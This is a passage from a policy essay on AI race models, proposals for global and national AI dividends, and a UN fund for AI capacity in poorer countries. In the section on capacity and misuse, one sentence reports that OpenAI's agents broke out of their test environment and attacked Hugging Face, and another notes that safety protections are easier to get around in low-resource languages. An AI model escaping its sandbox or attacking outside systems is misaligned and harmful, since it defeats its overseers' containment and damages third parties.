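The calculation assumes that the third developer can be bought off with money and that nobody else then threatens to enter. Gan's results also suggest that a new entrant raises the chance of catastrophe, which is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four. This comparison keeps the total danger at a given speed the same however many labs there are. If each new lab adds danger of its own, the labs may not race faster, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

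### When a laggard gambles

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a larger lead always makes the leader safer. But in practice, a developer that is behind may gamble on technology it does not yet understand. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies this possibility in a race between two states. Each state can deploy a technology now or first learn to use it more safely. Deploying a more powerful version raises a state's chance of winning, but also the chance of a disaster that harms both states.

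The laggard's choice depends on how much it hates to lose and on whether its inferior technology has a decent chance of winning. If enmity is moderate, or if the laggard is too weak to win even by taking risks, it waits, and helping it catch up makes the race more dangerous because it can now compete. If enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it takes those risks. Help then reduces the danger, because the laggard can get the same performance from a version it understands better.

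Most states outside the United States and China look more like the weak laggard. They are too far behind to gain anything from a reckless attempt, so technology that brought them close to the frontier would probably increase the risk. The case for helping a laggard catch up is stronger when it is a hostile state already near the leader, but the leader would be least willing to help such a state.

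Reducing enmity is a safer aim whether the laggard is strong or weak. Stafford and colleagues find that higher enmity never lowers the chance of disaster, at least if the states settle on the least risky strategies open to them. If money makes losing more bearable, it should therefore help in both cases.

Theorists disagree about whether a close race has to be dangerous. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that are at risk once their AI is more advanced than safety research can handle. If the firms are level, both pause when they are not far past that point and race when they are. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) find that states compete less when they discover they are far apart, but cut safety drastically when they discover they are close. An agreement that requires members to reveal their progress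 could therefore calm some races and intensify others.

### An experiment on falling behind

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested some of these ideas on people. They recruited participants online and paired them, and each person played a company in a technology race. The main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs and 2,888 decisions.

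In each round, both players chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also paid more in every round. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player who was ahead at the end won a prize worth £2, but could lose everything earned in the race. This risk rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

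Players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted safer play at 90% than at 60%. Players' general willingness to take risks, which the researchers measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict their choices.

What the opponent had just done was a better guide. In the fullest analysis, a player with an even chance of choosing Unsafe after two Safe moves would have had a 65% chance if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. (The regression coefficient was 0.607, with p = 0.002.)

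The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker, despite the paper's title. If both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further behind would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 57% (the coefficient on being ahead was −0.296, with p = 0.048). The effect is not statistically significant if the analysis doesn't account for the player's first-round behavior. For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect is in the opposite direction. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so the result needs confirming in a new experiment.

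The experiment provides even less evidence about sharing the prize, because the winner took all of it except after a tie. An accident also hurt only the player who had taken the risks. A direct test would give the loser 20% or 40% of the prize in some groups and measure whether people in those groups chose Safe more often. Fernández Domingos and Han cite earlier contest experiments in which people took greater risks when the winner's share of the prize was larger, which is closer to what a windfall clause would change.

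### Sharing money and sharing technology

Armstrong and colleagues list sharing technology among the ways to reduce enmity, along with building trust and merging projects. But in their model the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, and sharing technology can reduce both. The table compares this with sharing money, again starting from a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5. The pledge is half the prize, and the donation enmity is 0.4.

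| What the firms share | Lead | Enmity in effect | Leader's safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Half the prize | 0.2 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| Technology that halves the lead | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Both | 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.32 |

If the leader gives away half its lead, it is safer only if doing so also reduces enmity by more than half. Otherwise it needs to share money too. The firms would have to pledge about 63% of the prize to get back to a safety level of 0.4.

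A leader that is far ahead can safely give up more of its lead. With a lead of 0.8 and an enmity of 0.5, for example, it could give up 0.3 of its lead and still be completely safe. Sharing access to finished AI systems also reduces its lead less than sharing chips or training methods does.

Even safety research can make an AI race more dangerous. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, with an enmity of 0.3, neither state uses its most powerful technology as long as each attempt carries more than about a 20% chance of disaster. If safety research lowers that chance to just under 17%, both states use the technology at every stage of the race, and the overall risk is higher than before. A larger improvement would make the race safer. The states might therefore do better to wait and share a major safety advance than to share each small one as it comes.

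Gan describes a case in which sharing technology would slow a race. If every lab immediately published all its findings about AI capabilities, no lab could get ahead by being faster, and all of them would slow to the pace set by the common rule. This differs from the other models, in which technology passes from a leader to a rival that can still win. The result depends on complete and immediate publication. A delay gives the publisher a head start, secret research restarts the race, and foreign labs that publish nothing can use the others' findings to overtake them.

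Paying a recipient does not narrow the lead as long as the recipient cannot spend the money on the race. A windfall clause meets this condition almost automatically, because it pays only after someone has won. But recipients who doubt a promise of money so far off may ask for some of it now. Unless the payer can control how they spend it, an early payment may narrow the lead just as sharing the technology would.

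## Dividends paid to people across the world

A global AI dividend would pay individuals in every country a regular sum from the gains of AI. Its supporters want the money to go straight to people, partly because many people distrust their governments. But governments decide whether a country stays in a shared project, and a dividend would affect that decision only indirectly. The plans that made the most political progress in 2026 would also pay people in only one country.

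### The Windfall Trust's proposal

In *The Missing Institution*, Anna Yelizarova proposes a fund that would hold AI wealth on behalf of humanity and pay people from it. She is a founding researcher of the Windfall Trust, a nonprofit that began as a project of the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from advanced technology. According to the institute's *The Windfall Trust*, the aim is to create a fund in which everyone born on earth would have a share.

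Yelizarova considers, but does not predict, a future in which AI does more and more of the work, wages no longer spread the gains of growth, and the owners of AI and computing power collect most of the income. Poor countries would suffer most because they have little tax revenue to support people who lose their jobs.

Yelizarova considers the original windfall clause too weak a source of money, because companies can shift, hide or reinvest their profits. The fund could instead hold shares in companies that gain from AI, but it would have to pick them early. AI providers could require large customers that replace many workers to pay into the fund as a condition of access, but a provider that did this alone might lose those customers. Governments could also tax AI gains and pass on part of the revenue, if they were willing to send it abroad. Yelizarova also suggests a bargain in which the public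 would receive an income in return for granting AI companies the broad copyright exemptions they want.

The payments would start in the poorest communities and reach more people as the fund grew, until everyone received a basic income from it. Yelizarova wants each person to have a legal claim to the money, so that it is a right rather than charity, and she accepts that this would require new kinds of law.

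### What earlier dividends show

Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth for decades. Residents have no ownership rights in the fund, and Yelizarova notes that the state can reduce or pause the payments in a budget crisis. The amount also varies enough from year to year to be hard for residents to plan around. It was $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025.

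The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, a Native American tribe, gives its members a firmer right to payment. It pays them between $3,000 and $6,000 twice a year from a fund built on casino revenue, and tribal law protects the payments. Children's shares stay in a trust until the children grow up. However, the recipients also govern the tribe, while recipients of a global dividend would have no government of their own that could make the fund pay.

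Russia's experience after the Soviet collapse shows that giving people ownership does not ensure they keep it. The government gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, but most people needed cash and knew little about markets, so they sold their vouchers cheaply to brokers. A small group ended up with much of the country's industry. Czechoslovakia also used vouchers, with better results. Yelizarova attributes this to its public information campaigns and more stable economy, but two cases are too few to tell which mattered more.

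The Russian case is a reason to prevent people from selling their claims on a global fund, because investors might buy up the claims of people who urgently needed cash. A ban on sales would rule out O'Keefe's idea of turning claims on a windfall into tradable securities.

### The national alternatives

In June 2026 Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. It covers companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI services, AI data centres, AI chips or advanced robotics. Each company would have to issue new shares to the government until the government owned half of it. A company with other businesses would first have to separate them from its AI business.

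Each year Congress could spend up to 5% of the fund's average market value, less running costs. The money could fund "direct payments to the American people" and services such as health care, education and housing. Congress would decide later whether the payments went only to citizens or to all residents. People abroad would receive nothing, although Sanders included a finding that the wealth AI generates "must benefit humanity".

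The bill had no other official sponsors when Sanders introduced it, Munis (2026) reported in *'Make AI work for ordinary people'*. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) called the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" in April. The main passage, which Gardels quotes in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, promises "every citizen" a stake in AI-driven growth. The fund would invest in AI companies and in businesses that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. OpenAI did not settle who would supply the initial money. *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI's paper, describes its ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory". It focuses mostly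 on the United States but adds that the solutions "must ultimately be global", as The Decoder reported.

OpenAI later discussed 5% stakes in AI companies with the Trump administration, and these would go into a purely American fund modelled on Alaska's, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026). This would probably need an act of Congress. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Sanders that he supported public ownership of shares in AI companies but not a 50% stake.

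In *A Piece of the Machine* (2026), the British MP Liam Byrne called for a permanent National AI Dividend Fund. It would take a share of the gains when public money, infrastructure or data helped a private company profit. For example, Britain has offered some companies electricity grid connections no earlier than 2033, so an earlier connection would be worth a lot to them. The fund is for the British public, 65% of whom expect AI's economic benefits to go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies. The proposal was not government policy when Byrne published it in August.

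Trump Accounts, an existing American scheme, could distribute AI wealth. They are investment accounts for American children, and the government puts $1,000 into the account of each child born between 2025 and 2028. They held more than $9 billion by 1 December, according to the White House's *Trump Accounts Top $9 Billion* (2026). Revell (2026), in *Trump Accounts explained*, reports that Elon Musk and his company SpaceX, which also develops AI, will give two SpaceX shares to every active account. Munis notes that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent favours adding shares in AI companies to the accounts. Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026) describes another plan that would pay only Americans, which Bores, a congressional candidate, offered in April.

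### What each person would get

Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund could pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. A 5% payout from a $7 trillion fund would be $350 billion. The table shows the payment per person if that sum, or any of three smaller ones, were divided among 340 million Americans, 8.2 billion people worldwide, or the poorest tenth of the world's population.

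| Source of the money | Yearly total | Per American | Per person worldwide | Per person in the poorest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of Sanders's $7 trillion fund | $350 billion | $1,030 | $43 | $427 |
| 2020 windfall clause, one company with profits of 2% of gross world product | $264 billion | $776 | $32 | $322 |
| 5% of a fund holding 5% of the companies in Sanders's estimate | $35 billion | $103 | $4.27 | $43 |
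| 5% of a fund holding 5% of OpenAI | $3.1 billion | $9 | $0.38 | $3.80 |

Even Sanders's fund would give each person in the world only about 12 cents a day. To pay everyone $1,000 a year at the same payout rate, a fund would need $164 trillion, which is more than the world economy produces in a year. If Sanders's fund started with the poorest tenth, each of them would get $1.17 a day, a large sum for someone living on less than $3, especially since a dollar buys more in most poor countries.

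The $350 billion may also be hard to raise in cash. The bill would not require the fund to sell shares to make payouts. If the fund kept all its shares, it would depend on the companies' dividends. It would own half of every class of shares, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion in total for the fund to receive $350 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic have both struggled to make a profit, according to an essay in Prospect, although Anthropic reported one for the second quarter of 2026.

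A levy on revenue would provide cash sooner. Equal Right's *How an AI Commons Fund can deliver UBI for All* suggests taking 10% to 15% of AI companies' revenue above $1 billion. At 10%, OpenAI and Anthropic would together owe roughly $11 billion a year, or about $1.30 per person worldwide.

### How people want the money shared

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* reports a 2026 survey, run with the Windfall Trust, of 1,041 people in 64 countries.

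| Question | Most popular answer | Other answers |
|---|---|---|
| Why should people share AI's benefits? | AI builds on shared human knowledge: 46% | To compensate for lost jobs: 32%; because companies trained AI on personal data without consent: 13% |
| What would you want for your community if AI automated many jobs? | Free public services: 57% | Direct cash: 10% |
| How should a global AI fund deliver resources? | Cash straight to people: 67% | Government grants or better public services: 9% |
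| Which regions should come first? | The poorest, even if AI did not cause their poverty: 64% | |
| What should a fund with a limited budget do? | Give more to fewer people in genuine need: 55% | |
| Who should run the fund once it is global? | A large representative council: 69% | |

The answers about services and cash seem to conflict. The Collective Intelligence Project suspects that people want public services but don't trust public institutions to provide them. Fifty-six percent of respondents distrusted their government, and nearly half named corruption as a concern about an AI wealth fund. Only 11% wanted governments to appoint the council's members.

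These results are only a rough guide to world opinion. The sample averages about 16 people per country. The organisers recruited participants through Prolific, an online research platform, and 67% were under 35. People without reliable internet access could not take part, so the survey largely missed the people most respondents wanted to help first. The fund was also hypothetical, and it is easier to be generous when doing so does not reduce one's own payment.

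The respondents' preferences suit a fund whose purpose is fairness. They are less suited to keeping countries in a shared project, because money that bypasses governments gives the project little influence over them. If governments had little say in the council, they would also find it hard to stop payments to a country that had left.

### Whether a dividend would keep a government in

Suppose everyone in the world received $43 a year. Kazakhstan's 21 million people would get a total of about $900 million, but its government would get nothing directly. If the payment were unconditional, people would keep receiving it even if Kazakhstan joined a rival AI project, so it would give the government no reason not to join.

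An equal payment per person also gives the most money to the most populous countries, regardless of how much they could contribute to a rival AI project. People in China would receive about $60 billion in total, while those in the United Arab Emirates, a country of about 11 million whose companies have pursued frontier AI, would receive less than $500 million.

A supporter could reply that people who receive dividends will press their governments to keep the arrangement. This is plausible where voters can punish a government that costs them money. Alaska's dividend has survived for decades even though the state can reduce it. But recipients cannot always protect the amount, which fell from $3,284 to $1,000 in three years.

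An unconditional dividend would also give people little financial reason to protect the shared project. Suppose Kazakhstan's departure damaged the project so badly that the fund's yearly payout fell by $10 billion. The loss would be spread across everyone in the world, so each Kazakh would lose about $1.20 a year. A gain of a few dollars per person from the rival project would easily make up for that.

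Kazakhs would have more reason to object if leaving cost them the whole $43. But the fund would then be punishing people for their government's decision, including people who had no chance to vote against it. It would also have to break Yelizarova's promise that each person has a legal claim to the money. The more firmly the law protects that claim, the harder it is to use the dividend to influence a government.

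Even a conditional dividend would have the most influence in countries that could probably do little to help a rival. A payment of $427 could matter a great deal to voters in a very poor country, but few people in the Emirates would notice $43. A rival's backers could also promise their own dividend, or offer a government chips and investment that it valued more than the payments to its citizens.

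An unconditional dividend might still make a race less intense, as a shared pledge does in the model by Bova and colleagues. If the leading American and Chinese developers all promised to pay the same worldwide dividend, people in both countries would receive it whoever won. Their governments would then have somewhat less reason to fear losing, though the dividend would do little to reassure a government worried about military power.

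### National funds and claims against sharing abroad

A national dividend gives voters a direct interest in keeping the money at home. If Sanders's fund paid each American $1,030 a year, sending a tenth of it abroad would cost each of them $103. Split equally among everyone else in the world, that would be about $4.45 per person. An American politician would struggle to defend to voters sharing the whole sum equally worldwide, since it would cost each American almost $1,000 a year and people in China would together receive four times as much as people in the United States.

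Public ownership also gives a government a reason to want its own companies to win. The essay in Prospect argues that a government with hundreds of billions of dollars in AI shares would be reluctant to regulate the companies strictly and might ban Chinese competitors. It compares this to Norway, which has built a fund of more than $2 trillion from petroleum revenue and still issues new oil and gas licences despite its progress on environmental sustainability. If ordinary Americans owned half of their country's leading AI companies, they would have more to lose from a Chinese victory, which could intensify a race between the two countries.

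Sanders wants public ownership to have the opposite effect. A seven-member commission would vote the government's shares and choose directors, who could put public safety ahead of profit. These directors might persuade an individual company to slow down. But the bill would bar the commission from voting in ways that coordinate competing companies' conduct, so its votes could not make several American developers slow down together, and it would have no power over Chinese developers.

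A national fund could also be a first step towards paying dividends abroad. Equal Right, a campaign group, wants to expand Sanders's idea into a "Global AI Commons Fund". A government that already owned shares could promise by treaty to transfer some of them, which might be more credible than promising to tax its companies later.

Other countries could copy Byrne's approach and ask for a share of the gains in return for things that AI companies need. Kazakhstan, for example, could offer electricity and minerals. Unlike an equal payment per person, this would direct money to countries with something useful to offer a rival, but it would leave out countries with nothing to sell.

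Sharing a national fund's money abroad will be easier to arrange before the fund makes its first payment. Yelizarova similarly concludes from the voucher schemes that people need to trust, understand and protect a system for sharing wealth before anyone captures the wealth. If the law reserved a tenth of Sanders's payout for other countries from the start, the first payment to each American would be about $926, and nobody would see an existing payment shrink. The poorest tenth of the world's people, for whom Sanders's bill reserves nothing, would receive about $43 each.

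## International funds for building AI capacity

A capacity fund pays for what countries need to use or build AI, such as training, datasets, computing power and models. It works mainly through governments and public institutions, which have more influence than individual citizens over whether a country joins a rival project. It could also start spending years before any AI company earns a windfall. But recipients keep much of what the fund pays for, and might use it to build or join a rival project.

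### The UN proposal

In 2024 UN member states asked Secretary-General António Guterres for ways to finance AI capacity in poorer countries. His response, the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (July 2025), proposes a Global Fund for AI and sorts countries into five tiers.

| Tier | What a country typically has |
|---|---|
| 0: AI nascent | Unreliable internet and electricity, few experts, little usable data, often no national AI strategy |
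| 1: AI experimenters | Basic computing in universities or government, a few specialists, trials in health, education or farming |
| 2: AI ready | National data centres or computing clusters, stronger university courses, some start-ups |
| 3: AI-enabled | AI in wide use, national computing platforms, access to advanced cloud services |
| 4: AI developers | The ability to train large general-purpose models, and frontier research |

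The fund would concentrate on tier 0 and help a first group of countries reach tier 1 within two to four years. The goal is what Guterres calls a "minimum irreducible" capacity, which means having enough skills, data and computing power to adapt existing models to local problems, along with a national strategy and a part in international cooperation. In 2024, 59% of UN members and 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy.

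Guterres suggests starting with $1 billion to $3 billion. The UN counts 92 countries as vulnerable because they are least developed, landlocked and developing, or small islands. An equal split would give each country $11 million to $33 million. The complex planned at Ekibastuz in Kazakhstan will cost about $100,000 for each of its 100,000 graphics processors, including buildings and other equipment. At that price, $33 million would pay for 330 processors, with nothing left for training or data.

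Most of the money would come from voluntary contributions by governments and philanthropies, and development banks could add loans. Guterres also lists less conventional sources:

- Large technology platforms could donate 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of their transactions.
- Donors could sign binding pledges for many years ahead, and a treasury could sell bonds against those pledges to raise the money at once.
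- Creditors could cancel a country's debt if it invested the same amount in AI capacity.

To raise $3 billion from platform donations, platforms handling $6 trillion in transactions would have to donate at the top rate, or platforms handling $30 trillion at the bottom rate. Guterres compares the idea to a charge on airline tickets that has raised more than $2.5 billion for global health since 2006. At that pace, raising $3 billion would take more than twenty years. The airline charge is also mandatory in the countries that adopted it, whereas platforms could decline to donate, as nearly every company has declined to pay into the Cali Fund.

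### Whether companies would spread AI anyway

A fund may be unnecessary if companies are already bringing AI to poor countries. Guterres himself told delegates in Geneva in July 2026 that AI reached a billion people in two years, while the internet took 15 (United Nations, *Setting the Scene*). Models of a given ability get cheaper every year, and people can download many of them for free.

Guterres replies that private investors will not pay for the groundwork in tiers 0 and 1, because the likely returns are too low for the risk. A third of humanity is still offline, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026), and a cheap model is no use to people without a connection. Global Issues' *Global AI Governance Cannot Wait As the Digital Divide Widens* (2026) reports that he also said many developing countries receive "just a trickle" of private AI investment, though he gave no figures for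 them.

People who are online may still get worse service from AI. In November 2026 the UN's scientific panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, reported large gaps in how well AI systems perform in many underrepresented languages. The panel also found that access to AI does not by itself ensure that a country benefits, according to the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, which summarises its findings. Markets seem to spread AI quickly to people who already have electricity and a phone and speak a widely used language, so the case for a fund is much stronger for everyone else.

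The objection is a bigger problem for using a fund to keep countries in a shared project. Suppose a fund builds something worth 10 to a country, but companies would have provided 8 of that anyway. The country gains only 2 from the fund, so it has much less reason to stay than the fund's budget suggests.

### Two years of discussion

Guterres set a target of $3 billion in February 2026, at an AI summit in New Delhi. UN Geneva's *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* quotes him calling this "less than one per cent of the annual revenue of a single tech company." That is true only of a company with annual revenue above $300 billion. The target is about 6% of OpenAI's annualized revenue at the end of November.

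The fund was still a proposal when governments met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Guterres told them that he would "shortly" submit his recommendations for it to the General Assembly. He said that private investment in AI infrastructure had approached half a trillion dollars the year before, and that public investment in AI capacity for developing countries was "a rounding error" by comparison. In its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance July 2026* (2026), the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, urged the meeting to establish the fund. In Shanghai, ten days after the meeting ended, Guterres again promised to present his recommendations soon.

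A related plan, for a UN-supported network that will share knowledge and train people, had moved faster. More than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres for it. Governments can join by offering an existing institution's expertise, which is easier than finding new money.

Delegations from 163 countries attended the Geneva meeting, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The two ambassadors who chaired it published their summary on 8 September. They saw growing agreement that "sustained investment" in AI capacity was essential, according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, but this agreement is not a pledge to invest. The next session is in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026).

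The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that 128 of 194 speakers mentioned AI at the General Assembly in September, up from five speakers four years earlier. It also reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned the Security Council that international dialogue on AI must not "drift toward global governance". He was discussing AI risks, not the fund, but a government with that view is unlikely to donate to a new UN body. No public pledge to the fund appears to have followed by early December. Guterres leaves office at the end of the month, so his successor will probably have to raise the money.

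Some donors are planning to spend through other channels. The Gates Foundation pledged $1 billion in September to widen access to AI, according to AsiaOne's *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality* (2026). In October, the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme were starting to implement their AI 10 Billion Initiative, beginning with five countries (Whitehead, *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation*, 2026). Such plans can be vague. African governments and their partners resolved in early 2025 to set up a $60 billion AI fund. A few months later, Guterres noted that several recent announcements, which he did not name, had not identified where the money would come from.

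### What the UN already has to spend

The UN has run a much smaller Digital Cooperation Fund since 2023. The fund's annual report for 2025, *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2026), puts total commitments at $8.6 million by March 2026. Guterres's target is about 350 times as large. Commitments are promises, so the fund may have spent less.

The money comes from nine governments and three private donors, and the largest commitment is $2 million. The donors include the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which have the capital to help a rival project. The United States and China are not donors.

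The fund mostly pays for meetings, guidance and coordination, which may be useful but do not give poor countries computing power. It supported the process that led to the UN's scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. It has also developed safeguards for digital public infrastructure (shared systems such as digital identity and payments). Nine countries are implementing these safeguards, and 16 more have asked for help with them. An open-source software event the fund supported in 2025 drew more than 1,000 people from 75 countries.

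For its next phase, the fund is seeking $4 million for the safeguards, $2 million for a network of mayors and $1.5 million for open-source software. The $7.5 million total is nearly as much as donors had committed since the fund began. The fund's record is weak evidence about a larger fund because it never asked for billions, but it suggests that the UN would have to build most of the donor base for a $3 billion fund from scratch.

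### How governments have kept a similar promise

The longest-running test of voluntary pledges is the UN's target for foreign aid. In 1970 the General Assembly called on rich countries to give 0.7% of their national income in aid by the mid-1970s. In 2024 the main donor countries gave about $212 billion, or 0.33% of their combined income, by the OECD's count. Only Denmark, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden reached the target. If every donor had reached it, poorer countries would have received almost $240 billion more that year, 80 times what Guterres is asking for. The United States, Germany and Britain have cut their aid since then.

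Britain shows that a government can meet an aid target and later cut aid below it. Its aid reached the target of 0.7% of national income in 2013, and the government wrote the target into law in 2015. The government cut aid to 0.5% in 2021, citing the cost of the pandemic, and in 2025 it announced a further cut to 0.3% by 2027 to pay for defence. The law did not prevent these cuts, because it only required ministers to explain to Parliament why they had missed the target.

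A government considering a rival project could reasonably discount a promise of AI aid in the same way. In the introduction's example, a state needs an extra 4 to make staying worthwhile. If donors delivered about 47% of what they promised, as they did with the aid target in 2024, they would have to promise 8.5 to deliver 4.

Voluntary funds for a single purpose have done better. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria has paid out more than $65 billion since 2002, or about $2.8 billion a year. Guterres's $3 billion target is roughly what that fund spends in a year, so it is well within what donors can raise for a cause they care about. But a national AI strategy is harder to get excited about than treatment for a deadly disease, which has results that voters can easily understand.

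Donors can also make a promise harder to break by making it legally binding. A fund that finances Gavi, an alliance that pays for vaccines in poor countries, collects binding pledges lasting 10 to 20 years. The World Bank sells bonds backed by the pledges, so Gavi gets the money early and the donors repay the investors later. This nearly doubled Gavi's funding in its first five years. Guterres thinks similar bonds would suit data centres, which are expensive to build. But AI chips age quickly, so donors could still be paying for them long after the recipient had replaced them.

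### How aid can make a rival more attractive

Bonds for data centres might also make a shared project harder to hold together. In the earlier three-bloc example, the full project makes 100, but the blocs need a total of one and a half times what a pair can make to stay together. If a pair can make 80, they need 120, so the outside payment is 20.

Suppose donors help each bloc build large data centres, and a pair of blocs can now make 90. The blocs then need 135 in total to stay together. If the full project still makes 100, the outside payment rises from 20 to 35, on top of the cost of the data centres. The aid may also make the full project more productive, but the project would have to make 115 to keep the payment at 20, because it must make an extra 15 for every extra 10 that a pair can make.

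Aid can even break up a stable project. When each pair of blocs can earn 60, the blocs need no outside money. If aid raises each pair's earnings to 70, the total needed rises to 105, which leaves the project 5 short.

The effect is smaller if only one bloc receives aid, but that bloc can then demand more. If C gets the data centres, A and C could make 70 together, as could B and C, while A and B could still make only 60. The three then need exactly 100 to stay together, and the only division that works is 30 each for A and B and 40 for C. Before the aid, C might have accepted as little as 20.

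Computing power matters most when it replaces something that only one member can supply. In the earlier case where A controls the chips and can make 80 with either B or C, the project is stable only because B and C can make so little without A. If donors give B and C their own computing power, the project stays stable as long as the two can make no more than 40 without A. If they can make 60, the project needs 10 from outside to stay stable, and if they can make 80, it needs 20.

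Cash would not have this effect if the recipient had to return it on leaving, but a data centre stays where it is and trained engineers keep their skills. Cloud computing is closer to cash, because the provider can switch it off. If each bloc received cloud services worth 6.7 to it, and all three lost them as soon as any bloc left, the services would cover the original gap of 20. Guterres recommends that the poorest countries have a small amount of local computing and get the rest from the cloud.

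The UN fund would have little to withhold from a country that left. Guterres suggests releasing some grants only when a country reaches agreed milestones, as the AIDS fund does. These milestones would measure progress in AI capacity, so a country would receive more as it became more capable, whatever project it supported. He also wants the fund to close once it has met its goals, which would leave recipients with the capacity and no further payments to lose.

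### Which kinds of capacity matter to a rival

Some aid could make a shared project more stable. If farmers and hospitals in the three blocs learn to use the project's models, the project becomes more valuable, and two blocs that broke away with worse models would gain less from the same users. The table gives illustrative figures for different kinds of aid.

| What the aid builds | Full project makes | A pair could make | Outside payment needed |
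|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Skills and applications that depend on the project's models | 110 | 82 | 13 |
| Skills and applications that work equally well with a rival's models | 110 | 90 | 25 |
| Computing power on the scale needed to train frontier models | 105 | 95 | 37.5 |

Training-scale computing has the strongest effect because a rival project cannot do without it. A country with a very large data centre could train its own model or rent the site to another project. In Guterres's scheme, countries build up the capacity to train large models only on the way to tier 4, and the fund would focus on tiers 0 and 1. An equal share might buy 330 processors, which would be too few to be useful to a frontier developer. Even if recipients pooled the whole $3 billion, it would pay for 30,000 processors, less than a third of the number planned for Ekibastuz.

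Whether funding electricity helps a rival AI project depends on what gets built. A reliable supply for schools and clinics adds almost nothing to a rival project, but a new power station that could run a large data centre might be just what it needs.

Better internet connections give a rival project little advantage, because they bring potential customers to the shared project too. Datasets in local languages also give a rival little advantage. They can greatly improve a health service in one country, but a developer could probably train a powerful model without them.

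Skills vary more in how useful they would be to a rival project. Germany's development agency runs a five-part course that teaches officials how to govern AI. According to Guterres, over 87% of graduates went on to implement national AI strategies within 18 months, although some would surely have done so anyway. These officials would be little help in building a frontier model. A researcher who can train one would be much more useful, but if that researcher takes a job abroad, the country that paid for the training gains little bargaining power.

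These differences would let a fund do a lot of good without much risk to a shared project. The UN's scientific panel found that building frontier models is not the only route to AI capacity, and that applications for specific tasks have already brought documented benefits in health and agriculture. But some governments want more than access to AI. According to CADE, the chairs' summary of the Geneva meeting stresses the need to build the capacity to develop and shape it as well. The aid that donors would find safest may therefore seem inadequate to recipient governments.

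A fund limited to the poorest countries would also exclude most of the states that could hurt a shared project by leaving it. Companies in the Emirates already develop large models, which puts the country near the top of Guterres's scale. Kazakhstan is one of the 92 vulnerable countries because it is landlocked, but its two national supercomputers suggest it has reached at least tier 2. To influence either government, donors would have to offer much more. The obvious things to offer are chips and data centres, which are also what would be most useful to a rival project.

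### Capacity and misuse

A capacity fund could also make AI easier to misuse if it gave more people powerful models and the computing power to run them. At the Security Council's meeting on frontier AI in September 2026, France argued that AI was making dangerous expertise in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry easier to obtain.

Funding the poorest countries would probably add little to this risk. Anyone with a decent computer and an internet connection can already download capable open models, and a crop-disease application would not help an attacker much. Leading developers can also cause serious incidents. In July, OpenAI's own agents broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

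Some spending on capacity would make AI safer. The scientific panel found that users can get around safety protections more easily in some languages with little training data. Companies are already selling AI to speakers of those languages, so this weakness exists with or without a fund. A fund could pay native speakers to help build tests that find it. Guterres's minimum capacity also includes training for regulators and legislators, who would otherwise have to rely on what companies told them.

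The risk of misuse grows as a fund moves from training people and supporting simple applications to providing more powerful systems. Someone planning a cyberattack needs only enough computing power to run an existing frontier model, which is far less than it takes to train one. Aid that is far too small to support a rival project could therefore still be dangerous if misused. A fund could reduce the danger by checking who uses its computing power and by giving people access to hosted models instead of copies they can modify, but recipients would then have less of the independence that many of them want.

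## Making payment depend on staying out of rival projects

A *conditional payment* stops if the recipient breaks an agreed rule, such as a ban on helping a rival project. The payer must be able to detect violations, and the recipient must be able to trust that the money will keep coming as long as it follows the rule.

### How a conditional payment works

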